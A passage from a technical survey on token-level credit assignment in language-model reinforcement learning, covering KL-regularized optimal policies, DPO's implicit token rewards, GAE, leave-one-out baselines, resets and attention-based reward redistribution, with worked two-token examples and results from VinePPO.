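Prefix values can also help without further training of the policy. Zhang, Hong and Yu (2025), in *Streaming Looking Ahead with Token-level Self-reward*, added a second channel to a language model that predicts the final score from an unfinished response. While writing, the model tries several continuations and follows the one with the highest predicted score. Its responses won 79.7 percent of comparisons against greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. Greedy decoding produces only one response, so this comparison doesn't show whether scoring unfinished responses beats writing several complete ones and keeping the best.

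### Deterministic transitions and board games

One objection is that the intermediate states are unnecessary because no new information arrives while the response is being generated. This is partly right, because when transitions are deterministic, a plan fixed at the start can score as well as a policy that decides step by step. A perfect planner could therefore choose the best response all at once.

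But chess and Go also have deterministic rules and a result that comes only at the end. Players and programs still evaluate positions in the middle of a game because they cannot follow every line of play to its end. Evaluating positions can also help when there is no opponent to create uncertainty, as with a language model. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares, a box pushed into the wrong corner makes the puzzle unsolvable, perhaps many moves before the player notices.

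Because transitions are deterministic, each action leads to a known next state, but the actions still to come are uncertain. After choosing A as its first token, the model still has to sample its second.

### How a KL penalty puts a cost on every token

In the KL penalty, the reference model π_ref is usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. For one prompt, the quantity to maximize is then

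E[ R(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), where KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Like the log-probability of a response, the log-ratio is a sum over its tokens:

log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) = Σ_t log( π(y_t | s_t) / π_ref(y_t | s_t) )

Each token therefore has its own penalty, β times its log-ratio. Suppose that training raises the probability of A as the first token from 0.5 to 0.639 and lowers the probability of B from 0.5 to 0.361. With β = 1 and natural logarithms, picking A subtracts 0.245 from the reward before the model has written an answer, while picking B adds 0.325. The average penalty for the first token is about 0.039.

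Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q\**, see a contradiction in the standard practice. Developers learn the reward as a score for whole responses, as in a bandit problem, but then optimize it token by token, with a KL penalty that makes the reward nonzero before the response ends. This penalty does not settle whether the action is a token or the whole response. The token penalties add up to one number per response, which a method that treats the response as a single action can subtract from the score. Such a method loses only the information about which tokens incurred the penalty.

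### The optimal policy in both forms

With the KL penalty, the best possible policy has an exact formula. For whole responses it is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = E_ref[ exp(R(x, y)/β) | x ]

E_ref is the average over responses from the reference model, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, states the identity behind this result. For any policy π, the penalized objective equals

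β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the maximum is at π = π*.

This formula reweights complete responses, but a language model has to choose one token at a time. The quantity it needs for that is the soft value of a prefix:

V*(s) = β log E_ref[ exp(R(x, y)/β) | s ]

The average now runs over all the ways in which the reference model might finish from s. For a complete response, V* is just R(x, y). The ordinary value V(s) is the average score under the current policy, whereas V*(s) is the best achievable score from s onward after subtracting the KL cost. The optimal next-token probabilities are

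π*(y_t | s_t) = π_ref(y_t | s_t) exp( (V*(s_{t+1}) − V*(s_t)) / β )

The token-level formula follows from the response-level one by conditional probability. The sum of π* over all responses that begin with a prefix s is the reference model's probability of writing s, multiplied by exp(V*(s)/β) and divided by Z(x). The probability of the next token is the sum for s plus that token divided by the sum for s, so Z(x) cancels. In the other direction, multiplying the token probabilities cancels the intermediate soft values and leaves the reference model's probability of y times exp((R(x, y) − V*(x))/β). This is the response-level formula, because V*(x) = β log Z(x).

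Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, prove that every distribution over complete responses corresponds to exactly one set of next-token probabilities, and vice versa. But calculating those probabilities from the distribution is infeasible for a real model, because the computation required grows exponentially with the length of the response.

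Deterministic transitions enter at one step, which Zhou and colleagues mark in their derivation. In a general MDP without intermediate task rewards, the soft value of an action is the average of V* over the possible next states:

Q*(s_t, y_t) = E[ V*(s_{t+1}) ], and V*(s_t) = β log E_ref[ exp(Q*(s_t, y_t)/β) ]

When the next state is certain, the first average disappears. Then exp(V*(s_t)/β) is the average of exp(V*(s_{t+1})/β) under the reference policy. Repeating this step to the end of the response gives the formula for V*(s).

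With random transitions, the formula gives wrong values. Suppose that β = 1 and a tool determines the outcome, which is 1 or 0 with equal probability. The value is 0.5, because the model cannot influence the tool. The formula would give log(0.5e + 0.5) = 0.620, as if the model could make a 1 more likely by accepting a KL penalty. The simple form of the intermediate states' soft values therefore depends on deterministic transitions, the same property that seemed to make those states redundant.

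### The two-token example with β = 1

Take the model of the earlier example as the reference model. Its soft values are

V*(x, A) = log(0.8e + 0.2) ≈ 0.865

V*(x, B) = log(0.2e + 0.8) ≈ 0.295

V*(x) = log(0.5e + 0.5) ≈ 0.620

The optimal probability of A is therefore 0.5 × exp(0.865 − 0.620) ≈ 0.639. The table gives the result for all four responses. The last two columns show each token's log-ratio, which is the change in V* that the token causes.

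| Response | Reference probability | Optimal probability | First token's log-ratio | Second token's log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then right | 0.4 | 0.585 | +0.245 | +0.135 |
| A, then wrong | 0.1 | 0.054 | +0.245 | −0.865 |
| B, then right | 0.1 | 0.146 | −0.325 | +0.705 |
| B, then wrong | 0.4 | 0.215 | −0.325 | −0.295 |

The optimal policy answers correctly with probability 0.731 instead of 0.5. Its KL penalty is 0.111, so the soft value of the prompt is 0.731 − 0.111 = 0.620. The response-level formula gives the same probabilities without using prefixes, by multiplying the probability of each right answer by 1.46 and of each wrong answer by 0.54. The token-level formula also shows how much of each change comes from each token.

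As the penalty weight β approaches 0, the optimal policy approaches the reference model's distribution restricted to right answers, so the probability of A approaches four fifths, not 1. By then the second token is always right, so starting with B also earns a full score, and the remaining penalty favors keeping some probability on B.

Treating tokens as actions also does not determine which values to use. Replacing the changes in V* with the ordinary advantages from the earlier example (+0.3 and −0.3) gives A a probability of 0.646 instead of 0.639. Zhang shows that updates with ordinary advantages generally lead to a policy that differs from the response-level optimum, and that using the optimal soft values removes the difference.

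### Direct preference optimization as a token-level method

Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which people preferred. Write y^w for the preferred response and y^l for the other. DPO assumes that people choose y^w with probability σ(R(x, y^w) − R(x, y^l)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). Solving the response-level formula for the reward gives

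R(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + V*(x)

Both responses have the same prompt, so V*(x) cancels in the difference. Putting the model being trained in place of π* gives a loss that needs neither a separate reward model nor new samples:

−log σ( β log( π(y^w | x) / π_ref(y^w | x) ) − β log( π(y^l | x) / π_ref(y^l | x) ) )

This derivation treats the whole response as one action. Rafailov and colleagues start from tokens instead. With r(s_t, y_t) for the reward of a token, apart from the KL cost, the optimal policy satisfies

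β log( π*(y_t | s_t) / π_ref(y_t | s_t) ) = r(s_t, y_t) + V*(s_{t+1}) − V*(s_t)

Summing over the response cancels the intermediate soft values and leaves the same DPO loss, but the token-level view gives each token's log-ratio an interpretation. If training reaches the optimum, the log-ratio times β is that token's advantage under the penalized objective, as in the last two columns of the table. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) likewise treats the log-ratio as an implicit value function, and notes that DPO-style methods also apply to robotics problems with deterministic transitions.

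Rafailov and colleagues also prove that token rewards and optimal soft action values correspond one to one. The proof works backward from the ends of the responses and relies on the fact that a model never returns to an earlier prefix. They conclude that the numbers z_v that any language model computes for the next token are optimal action values for some reward. This holds even for a model without any preference training, and the reward may be one that nobody wants.

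Their experiments used Pythia 2.8B, a small language model, and the Reddit summarization task from the previous section. In one example, a user had received a job offer of $38,000. The researchers changed a correct summary so that the offer became "250k" and the entry-level job a "management position". The DPO model's token rewards identified both errors and changed little elsewhere, although its training data contained only judgments of whole summaries. The researchers present only a few such examples, do not report how often this works, and call for larger studies.

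A second experiment used beam search, which keeps several partial responses at each step and extends those with the highest total probability. If a DPO model's probabilities contain prefix values, this search should find better responses. On 256 test prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge, five beams raised the win rate by 10 to 15 percent over a single beam. Using more than five beams made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate. Rafailov and colleagues take this as a sign of over-optimization, in which the search exploits errors in the learned reward.

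The theory also explains the odd finding that preferred responses often become less likely during DPO training. The log-ratio, averaged over tokens drawn from the reference model, equals minus a KL divergence, so it cannot be positive. Developers commonly fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses first, which makes those responses resemble its samples. Their average log-ratio therefore has to fall as the DPO model moves away from the reference.

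### Many token rewards, one response score

Preferences depend only on the total reward of each response, and many divisions among the tokens give the same total. Let Φ be any function of the prefix that is 0 for the prompt and for complete responses. Replacing the token rewards by

r′(s_t, y_t) = r(s_t, y_t) + Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)

leaves every total unchanged. For the response "A, then right", the token rewards could be 0 and 1, or 0.8 and 0.2, or even 5 and −4. No number of comparisons between complete responses can reveal which of these is the true division.

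Rafailov and colleagues prove that all these rewards have the same optimal policy. DPO represents them by the advantages of that policy, so the ambiguity is harmless if training reaches the optimum for every possible response. But real data cover only a few responses, so different policies can fit them equally well.

Suppose every comparison is between "A, then right" and "B, then wrong", and the target difference in reward is 1. With β = 1, the model can fit these comparisons by raising the probability of A to 0.731 and leaving the second token alone. It can also leave that probability at 0.5 and make the second token more accurate. The DPO loss is the same either way, but all the credit goes to the first token in one case and to the second token in the other. Which solution training reaches depends on the network, the optimizer and the other examples. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge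 that the training data determine how closely the learned advantages match the true ones.

A real network may also be unable to represent the optimum. Blondel and colleagues prove the correspondence assuming that next-token scores can be any function of the prefix. In practice, the network has to compute V*, which summarizes every possible continuation, from the text so far. If its scores are off by at most ε, its distribution over responses of up to T tokens differs from the optimum by a KL divergence of at most 2Tε. For 1,000 tokens and ε = 0.01, that bound is 20, which guarantees very little.

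*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) constructs a case where this limit reverses a preference. The case has three possible responses and a policy with one adjustable parameter. DPO favors the second-best response, and the outcome depends on how many comparisons the data contain for each pair of responses.

### Later evidence on DPO's token rewards

An experiment by Blondel and colleagues supports the mathematics. They trained very small models, for which they could compute every probability, once with scores for whole sequences and once with next-token scores. Both versions reached the same minimum loss, and the formula converted one set of scores into the other. There is less evidence that DPO assigns credit to the right tokens in practice. *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a study of models that write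 database queries, accepts this claim but relies on Rafailov and colleagues for support.

Other researchers examined the token rewards and found them less convincing. In an example from *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025), DPO gave nearly uniform rewards across tokens. It marked down a few plain errors, such as a wrong number, but missed subtler differences between the two responses. *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows a grade-school math problem where DPO gave high rewards to line breaks in both the right and the wrong solution and overlooked the dollar amounts that determined which was right. These are selected examples too, and both come from papers that propose a replacement.

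*Se-DPO* (2026) tracked token rewards throughout a DPO training run. The ranking of tokens by reward gradually approached the final ranking, but the top fifth at earlier stages had limited overlap with the top fifth at the end. This is expected if the log-ratios become advantages only at the optimum, and it is a reason not to rely on them before then.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the summed log-ratios rank whole responses correctly. The researchers used a few hand-written responses to train models to prefer agreeing with a statement over disagreeing, then tested them on paraphrases of those responses. Ordinary reward models, which compute a score from the network's internal representation of the response, ranked all the paraphrased pairs correctly, while the log-ratios ranked about 2 percent correctly, far worse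 than guessing. Training had raised the probability of particular tokens, which can lower the probability of other wordings with the same meaning. On more realistic data, the log-ratios were again less reliable than ordinary reward models when the wording changed, but they matched or beat them when the subject changed, for instance from general chat to math or code.

Razin and colleagues also trained a model to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. Its log-ratios ranked the correct route higher in 99.3 percent of test pairs, yet the model could not write a single correct route. The formula for π* allows this because, with scores of 0 and 1, it multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(1/β), and the result may still be close to zero if the reference model almost never writes one. Good token rewards therefore don't guarantee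 that the model can generate correct responses.

Despite these doubts, Wu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning*, use log-ratios as credit during training. They sum a response's log-ratios up to the current token, subtract the group's average at the same position, and add the result to GRPO's advantage. They report test accuracy 12.9 percent higher than with GRPO. They justify the method on the grounds that any language model is optimal for some reward, but that reward need not be the one the evaluator gives. The log-ratios all start at zero and later reflect whatever training has changed so far, including its mistakes.

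Chen, Yang and colleagues treat each token as an action but reject DPO's token rewards. They learn token values from preference pairs in a separate model, so a token's reward no longer depends on how likely the policy is to write it. With PPO, this raised average accuracy on math problems by 5.85 points over a reward model that scores only the whole response, and by 4.56 points over a token-level reward model that derives its scores from generation probabilities.

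## Ways of dividing one final reward among the tokens

A response to a grade-school math problem has about 500 tokens, and a response to a hard competition problem can have more than 30,000, according to *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang's 2026 survey of credit assignment in language models. The evaluator gives the whole response a single number. Credit assignment means working out how much each token contributed to that number. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) traces the problem to a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky and attributes the difficulty to the delay between an action and its effect on the reward.

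The simplest solution is the uniform credit described earlier, which weights every token by the final reward and gives the right update on average. Schulman and colleagues list several other weights that give the same average update, including the reward that follows the action, the action value Q and the advantage A. Han and Hu similarly derive that R(x, y) can replace the advantage in the objective behind PPO. The weights differ in how noisy they make the updates.

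### The noise in uniform credit

In the two-token example, the response "A, then wrong" scores 0 and the prompt's value V(x) is 0.5. Uniform credit with V(x) as the baseline gives both tokens −0.5. The exact advantages are +0.3 for A and −0.8 for the wrong second token. Updating on this response with uniform credit therefore makes A less likely, although A was the better opening.

Other samples correct the mistake. Of the responses that start with A, 80 percent are right and 20 percent are wrong, so the average credit on A and its variance are

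0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.3

0.8 × (0.5 − 0.3)² + 0.2 × (−0.5 − 0.3)² = 0.16

With exact advantages, A gets +0.3 every time, so the average is the same as with uniform credit and the variance is 0. Uniform credit requires about 180 responses that start with A to estimate A's credit to within a tenth of its size (a standard error of 0.03), while exact advantages require only one.

The second token also gets the correct update on average. After A, uniform credit gives +0.5 to a right token and −0.5 to a wrong one, while the exact advantages are +0.2 and −0.8. Uniform credit is 0.3 higher in both cases. This difference depends only on the prefix, so it acts as a baseline and drops out of the average update.

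The noise comes from the other tokens. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) splits the uniform credit on a token into that token's own contribution and the sum of the other tokens' contributions. In "A, then wrong", the −0.5 on A is its own +0.3 plus the second token's −0.8. The variance of 0.16 equals the variance of the second token's advantage.

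Uniform credit becomes less accurate as responses get longer. Advantages average zero at every prefix, so they are uncorrelated, and their variances add up to the variance of the score. For scores of 0 and 1, that variance is at most 0.25, so a typical advantage in a 1,000-token response is at most about 0.016. If the model is right half the time, uniform credit gives each token +0.5 or −0.5, which is about thirty times the typical advantage.

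Schulman and colleagues write that the advantage gives "almost the lowest possible variance", and the example shows why they say "almost". Suppose a single parameter z controls the second token after A, and the probability of a right token is σ(z) = 0.8. The derivative of the log-probability is 0.2 for a right token and −0.8 for a wrong one. The table gives these derivatives multiplied by the credit under three baselines.

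| Baseline after A | Update from a right token | Update from a wrong token | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, the exact value | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.0576 |
| 0.5, as in uniform credit | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.0144 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |

The exact value is the noisiest of the three here because, unlike the best baseline, it does not account for the rare token's larger derivative. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) derives a baseline for each token from gradient sizes. It also notes that differences in score between whole responses usually outweigh differences between tokens, which is why removing the other tokens' noise matters more in a long response.

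### Group and leave-one-out baselines

In the example V(x) is known, but in training it has to be estimated. The cheapest way is RLOO's leave-one-out baseline, which for response i in a group of G is the average score of the others:

b_i = (1/(G − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} R(x, y_j)

Every token of response i gets the credit R(x, y_i) − b_i. The other responses are independent of y_i, so the baseline adds no bias, however small the group is. It does add noise, because b_i is an estimate with variance V(x)(1 − V(x))/(G − 1) when scores are 0 or 1. In the two-token example, this raises the variance of A's credit from 0.16 to 0.24 with four responses and to 0.18 with sixteen. With four responses, there is also a one-in-eight chance that all the scores are equal. Every credit is then zero, and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

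The method needs no extra network. It takes more sampling time, as Ahmadian and colleagues point out, but the extra responses also serve as training examples. Its main limit is that it estimates the value of the prompt but not of any later prefix. After B, the baseline is still about 0.5, although the chance of a right answer has fallen to 0.2. Sampling more responses can't remove the noise that comes from the other tokens.

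### A learned critic

PPO's critic, which predicts the value of every prefix, usually starts as a copy of the language model or the reward model, with a new output layer that produces one number. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025), in *VinePPO*, give the standard training loss, which compares each prediction V̂(s_t) with the score that the response finally received:

(1/T) Σ_t ½ (V̂(s_t) − R(x, y))²

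For a language model with 7 billion parameters, the critic and its optimizer take up an estimated 112 gigabytes, which doubles the total memory needed.

The critic's predictions then have to become credit. Let δ_t be the change in prediction that token t causes:

δ_t = V̂(s_{t+1}) − V̂(s_t) for t < T, and δ_T = R(x, y) − V̂(s_T)

If the critic is exact, δ_t is the advantage. If it is not, the later changes contain useful corrections. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman and colleagues introduced under that name, adds them with weights that shrink by a factor λ per token:

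Â_t = δ_t + λ δ_{t+1} + λ² δ_{t+2} + … + λ^(T−t) δ_T

At λ = 0, the credit is δ_t. At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and leave R(x, y) − V̂(s_t), the final score minus a baseline. That version is unbiased even if the critic is badly wrong, but it includes the noise from all later tokens.

Suppose that the critic correctly predicts 0.5 for the prompt but predicts 0.4 after A, where the true value is 0.8. Then δ_1 is −0.1 and δ_2 is R − 0.4, and the credit on A depends on λ as follows:

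| λ | Average credit on A | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | +0.28 | 0.144 |
| 1 | +0.30 | 0.16 |

At λ = 0, the credit on A is perfectly consistent but has the wrong sign. Schulman and colleagues consider bias more serious than noise because more samples average out noise, whereas a biased gradient can make training settle on a poor policy however many samples it uses. They also update the policy before the critic, because a critic that had memorized the batch would make every δ_t zero and leave the policy nothing to learn from.

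Their own experiments with simulated robots worked best with λ between about 0.9 and 0.99. With a language model, Ahmadian and colleagues got the highest reward at λ = 1, which fits their argument that the noise is mild in that setting. But *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* lists unstable training as the risk of a high λ.

### What λ does over a long response

Collecting the terms of GAE shows how much the real score counts:

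Â_t = (1 − λ) Σ_{k=1}^{T−t} λ^(k−1) V̂(s_{t+k}) + λ^(T−t) R(x, y) − V̂(s_t)

The credit is a weighted average of later predictions and the final score, minus the current prediction. The weights on the predictions and the score add up to 1, and the score's weight is λ^(T−t). It shrinks with the number of tokens between token t and the end:

| λ | 100 tokens before the end | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
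|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.006 | less than 10⁻²² | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | practically 0 |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At λ = 0.99, the credit given to a token 1,000 places from the end depends almost entirely on the critic's predictions over the next few hundred tokens. Whether the answer is right hardly affects the token's credit in that response. The outcome can still influence credit indirectly by training the critic, but only if the critic learns from the real score.

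Many implementations train the critic toward a target that is built with the same λ and consists mostly of the critic's own later predictions. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) identifies this as a cause of PPO's failures on long reasoning, because the score then barely reaches the early prefixes. The paper proposes using λ = 1 for the critic's targets, so that the critic learns from the actual score at every prefix, and keeping a lower λ for the policy. *Reinforced MLLM* (2025), a survey of reasoning in models that also process images, gives the policy's λ in this method as 0.95. Schulman and colleagues had noticed no difference between the two kinds of target in the robot experiments, where rewards arrived throughout the episode.

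Starting the critic as a copy of the reward model adds further bias, because the reward model learned to score finished responses and is poorly suited to predicting how unfinished ones will end. *VAPO* (2025) reports that applying PPO to long reasoning without correcting this makes response lengths collapse and worsens performance. VAPO first freezes the policy, samples responses from it, and trains the critic on their real scores until its predictions are good enough to begin training the policy. It also adapts λ to the length of the response. To keep the score's weight on the first token near 0.37 in a response of T tokens, λ has to be about 1 − 1/T, which is 0.999 for 1,000 tokens and 0.9999 for 10,000.

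When λ < 1, a token's credit depends mostly on nearby predictions, so a trainer can compute it before the response is complete. Yang and colleagues' method, T-PPO, uses this to update the policy from partial responses.

### Averaging the outcomes of resets

A reset restarts generation from a chosen prefix. The average score of K fresh continuations, used earlier to obtain reference values, can also take the critic's place in training. The difference between two such averages gives the credit:

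V̂_K(s_t) = (1/K) Σ_k R(continuation k), and Â_t = V̂_K(s_{t+1}) − V̂_K(s_t)

The estimate is unbiased for every K. If each score is either 0 or 1, its variance is V(s_t)(1 − V(s_t))/K, so it is noisiest when the two scores are equally likely and exact when the score is already certain.

For the token A in the example, the variance of the credit is (0.16 + 0.25)/K, where K is the number of continuations per prefix. One continuation gives a variance of 0.41, more than twice the 0.16 of uniform credit. Three give 0.14 and nine give 0.046. Resets therefore have lower variance than uniform credit only with three or more continuations per prefix.

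In a response of 1,000 tokens, sampling nine continuations from every prefix would take about 4.5 million new tokens, if each continuation is as long as the rest of the original. Kazemnejad and colleagues, who use nine by default, compute one advantage per reasoning step and give it to every token in the step. If the response has ten equal steps, sampling nine continuations from each of the nine boundaries between steps takes about 40,000 new tokens. Training steps with their method still took up to twice as long as PPO's with a 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long with a smaller one. The method uses the continuations only to estimate values and does not train the policy on them.

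Giving every token in a step the same advantage adds no bias. This is uniform credit applied within each step instead of across the whole response, so each token is affected only by noise from its own step. Zhang's survey describes a method called SPO that places the boundaries between steps where the reasoning moves from one subproblem to the next, such as from setting up an equation to solving it.

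Restarting a response by feeding the same text to the model again does not restore the internal state the model had while generating it, including stored intermediate results and the state of the random sampler. Zhang's survey cites evidence that this can add noise to token credit, and recommends measuring that noise by repeating supposedly identical restarts. The estimate is unbiased for the re-fed prefix, which may differ slightly from the prefix as first generated.

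### Scores from a process reward model

A process reward model is a network that scores each step of a response, whereas an ordinary reward model scores only the whole. Some learn from steps that people have marked right or wrong. Others learn from resets, as in Math-Shepherd, an early example described in Zhang's survey. It samples several continuations after each step and labels the step correct if enough of them reach the right answer. Such a model is close to a critic trained in advance, and Zhang treats process reward models as a form of credit assignment.

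The scores can be used in training in two ways. Let p_k be the predicted chance of success after step k, and p_0 the chance at the prompt. One way is to use the change p_k − p_{k−1} as the credit for step k. This resembles the advantage, and a filler step that doesn't change the chance of success earns nothing. The other way is to use p_k itself as the reward for step k. These rewards add up, so the model can increase its total by writing more steps. A proof of five steps that score 0.9 each earns 4.5, and the same proof cut into ten steps that score 0.9 each earns 9.

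The PURE method replaces the sum of the future step scores with their minimum, so good steps can't make up for a bad one. A solution with step scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 beats one with 0.7 and 0.7 under a sum, by 2.9 to 1.4, but loses under the minimum, by 0.2 to 0.7. The minimum suits proofs, where one invalid step invalidates the argument, but it would harshly penalize a response that makes an error and then corrects it.

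Wu and colleagues list practical objections to using a separate network to score prefixes. Human labels are hard to collect at scale, automatic labels are often unreliable, and the extra network uses memory that could hold larger batches. Labels made by resetting to a prefix and sampling continuations also depend on the model that wrote those continuations. As training improves the policy, the true values of the prefixes rise, and a fixed scorer becomes outdated.

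### Redistributing the score over the tokens

The remaining approach changes the rewards themselves. It replaces the single reward at the end with token rewards r′_1, …, r′_T that add up to it:

r′_1 + r′_2 + … + r′_T = R(x, y)

If the token rewards add up to the original final reward for every response, then every policy has the same expected total reward as before, so the best policy is also the same. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove this for reinforcement learning in general in *RUDDER*, and call two problems related in this way strictly return-equivalent.

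One way to guarantee the right total is to use differences of a prefix function Φ, as in the previous section. Here Φ equals 0 at the prompt and R(x, y) at the end:

r′_t = Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)

The intermediate values cancel again and leave R(x, y), so even a terrible Φ preserves the optimum. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) showed that adding such differences to existing rewards leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and that no other addition is guaranteed to do so without more knowledge of the problem. The extra reward a proof earns by having more steps is one of these other additions.

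A good Φ makes learning faster. Arjona-Medina and colleagues show that the ideal redistribution is the difference between successive action values. For a language model, this means using V(s_t) as Φ between the prompt and the end. "A, then wrong" then has rewards of +0.8 and −0.8. These are the exact advantages, except that the first also includes the prompt's value of 0.5. After A, the expected reward of the second token is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−0.8) = 0, so A can be credited without waiting for later rewards.

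In practice, RUDDER trains a network to predict the final score from each partial sequence and uses the differences between consecutive predictions as rewards. This is nearly the same as using a critic with λ = 0, except that a later reward corrects an earlier mistake, provided that the learning algorithm adds up the later rewards too. The correction works because the redistributed rewards still add up to the real score.

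### Redistribution by attention

In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chan, Sun and colleagues obtain token rewards at almost no extra cost. The reward model is a transformer, a network that computes its score by giving each token in the response an attention weight. They take these weights from the last layer, average them over its parallel attention units, and rescale them to add up to 1. With α_t for the weight of token t, the new rewards are

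r′_t = β α_t R(x, y) for t < T, and r′_T = β α_T R(x, y) + (1 − β) R(x, y)

Here β is a mixing parameter between 0 and 1, unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. The token rewards sum to R(x, y) for every β.

They compared this with the usual single reward at the end and with an even split, in which each token gets R(x, y)/T. All three methods used PPO with the same settings for each task. The table gives the average reward during training, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

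| Task and model | Attention weights | Single final reward | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive movie reviews, GPT-2 | 8.32 ± 0.16 | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 |
| Summarizing Reddit posts, GPT-J | 9.18 ± 0.17 | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 |
| Single-turn dialogue, OpenLLaMA 7B | 6.55 ± 0.04 | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 |

On movie reviews, the attention version matched ordinary training's best reward in fewer than half the steps. On summaries, the intervals overlap. In dialogue, an automatic judge preferred its responses to those from ordinary training 69 percent of the time. The even split did almost as well in dialogue, although it adds no information about which tokens mattered. When the researchers forced the movie reviews to be longer, ordinary training often collapsed while the even split stayed stable. A possible reason is that rewards along the way are multiplied by λ fewer times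 before they reach the early tokens. The researchers did not tune the settings extensively, so better settings might also have kept ordinary training stable.

Attention weights are never negative, so every token reward has the same sign as the score. In "A, then wrong", the exact advantages are positive for A and negative for the wrong second token, but this method gives both tokens 0 because the score is 0. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) divides credit first among sentences and then among the tokens in each sentence. It has the same limit, because it multiplies one advantage for the whole response by weights that are never negative. Zhang's survey describes an alternative, SCAR, that uses Shapley values from game theory. A segment's share is its average contribution over all the orders in which the segments could be added. These shares can be negative, but calculating them exactly for ten segments involves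 1,024 combinations.

Chan and colleagues' proof that dividing the reward by attention weights leaves the optimum unchanged also has a gap. They write the token rewards as differences of a function Φ, but Φ uses the score and attention weights of the finished response, so it is not a function of the prefix when the model samples its tokens at random. The return-equivalence argument still shows that the optimum is unchanged, because the token rewards add up to the final reward for every response.

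Individual updates can point away from the optimum even when the optimum itself is unchanged. Suppose that after A the model can choose between two endings, and β = 1. Ending u scores 0.9 and has an attention weight of 0.2, so its reward is 0.18 and A gets the other 0.72. Ending w scores 0.6 with a weight of 0.5, so its reward is 0.30. PPO assumes that a token cannot affect earlier rewards and credits it only with rewards from that token onward, so it would reinforce w more, though w is the worse ending. The assumption fails here because the second token changes how much attention A receives, and so changes A's reward. Differences of a function of the prefix alone avoid this, since A's reward is then the same whichever ending follows. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prefer differences of predictions partly for this reason, since methods that use information from later in the sequence can make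 the reward depend on more than the current state and action.

### The estimators compared

The table assumes a single final score and γ = 1. "Bias" refers to the average update, compared with the exact policy gradient.

| Method | Credit for token t | Extra cost | Bias | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out baseline | R(x, y) minus the average score of the other responses | Several responses per prompt | None | High, from all the other tokens |
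| Critic, λ = 1 | R(x, y) − V̂(s_t) | A second large network | None, even with a poor critic | High, from all the later tokens |
| Critic, λ < 1 | Weighted average of later predictions and the score, minus V̂(s_t) | A second large network | From the critic's errors, more so far from the end | Lower as λ falls |
| Resets | V̂_K(s_{t+1}) − V̂_K(s_t) | K continuations from each chosen prefix | None, if re-feeding restores the prefix | Falls in proportion to 1/K |
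| Process reward model | Change in the predicted chance of success over the step | Step labels and another network | From the scorer's errors and age | Low |
| Attention weights | Sum of the redistributed rewards from token t onward, minus a baseline | Almost none beyond PPO's critic | Possible, because the weights depend on later tokens | Lower than with a single final reward in the dialogue test |

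## Evidence on whether token-level values improve training

Exact prefix values would make training less noisy without changing the average update. In practice, values must be estimated, which takes compute and introduces errors, so only experiments can show whether they help. Most of these experiments use mathematics problems because a program can easily check the answers.

### Replacing PPO's critic with resets

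Although PPO has a critic, it often does no better on reasoning than methods without one. Kazemnejad and colleagues tested whether a poor critic is the reason. Their method, VinePPO, keeps PPO's update but estimates values from nine continuations sampled at each boundary between reasoning steps, instead of using a critic. They tested it with RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B on GSM8K and the harder MATH dataset. Every method trained on 64 responses per question, and VinePPO used the settings that the researchers had tuned for PPO.

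VinePPO had higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO with both models on both datasets, and its lead was larger on MATH. The continuations made each training step slower, but VinePPO needed fewer steps than PPO. It matched PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time and a ninth of the steps with the 1.1B model, and in about two thirds of the time and a little over a third of the steps with the 7B model. The comparison with GRPO and RLOO doesn't show which method is best for a fixed amount of computation, because it equalized only the number of training responses, and VinePPO generated its continuations in addition to those.

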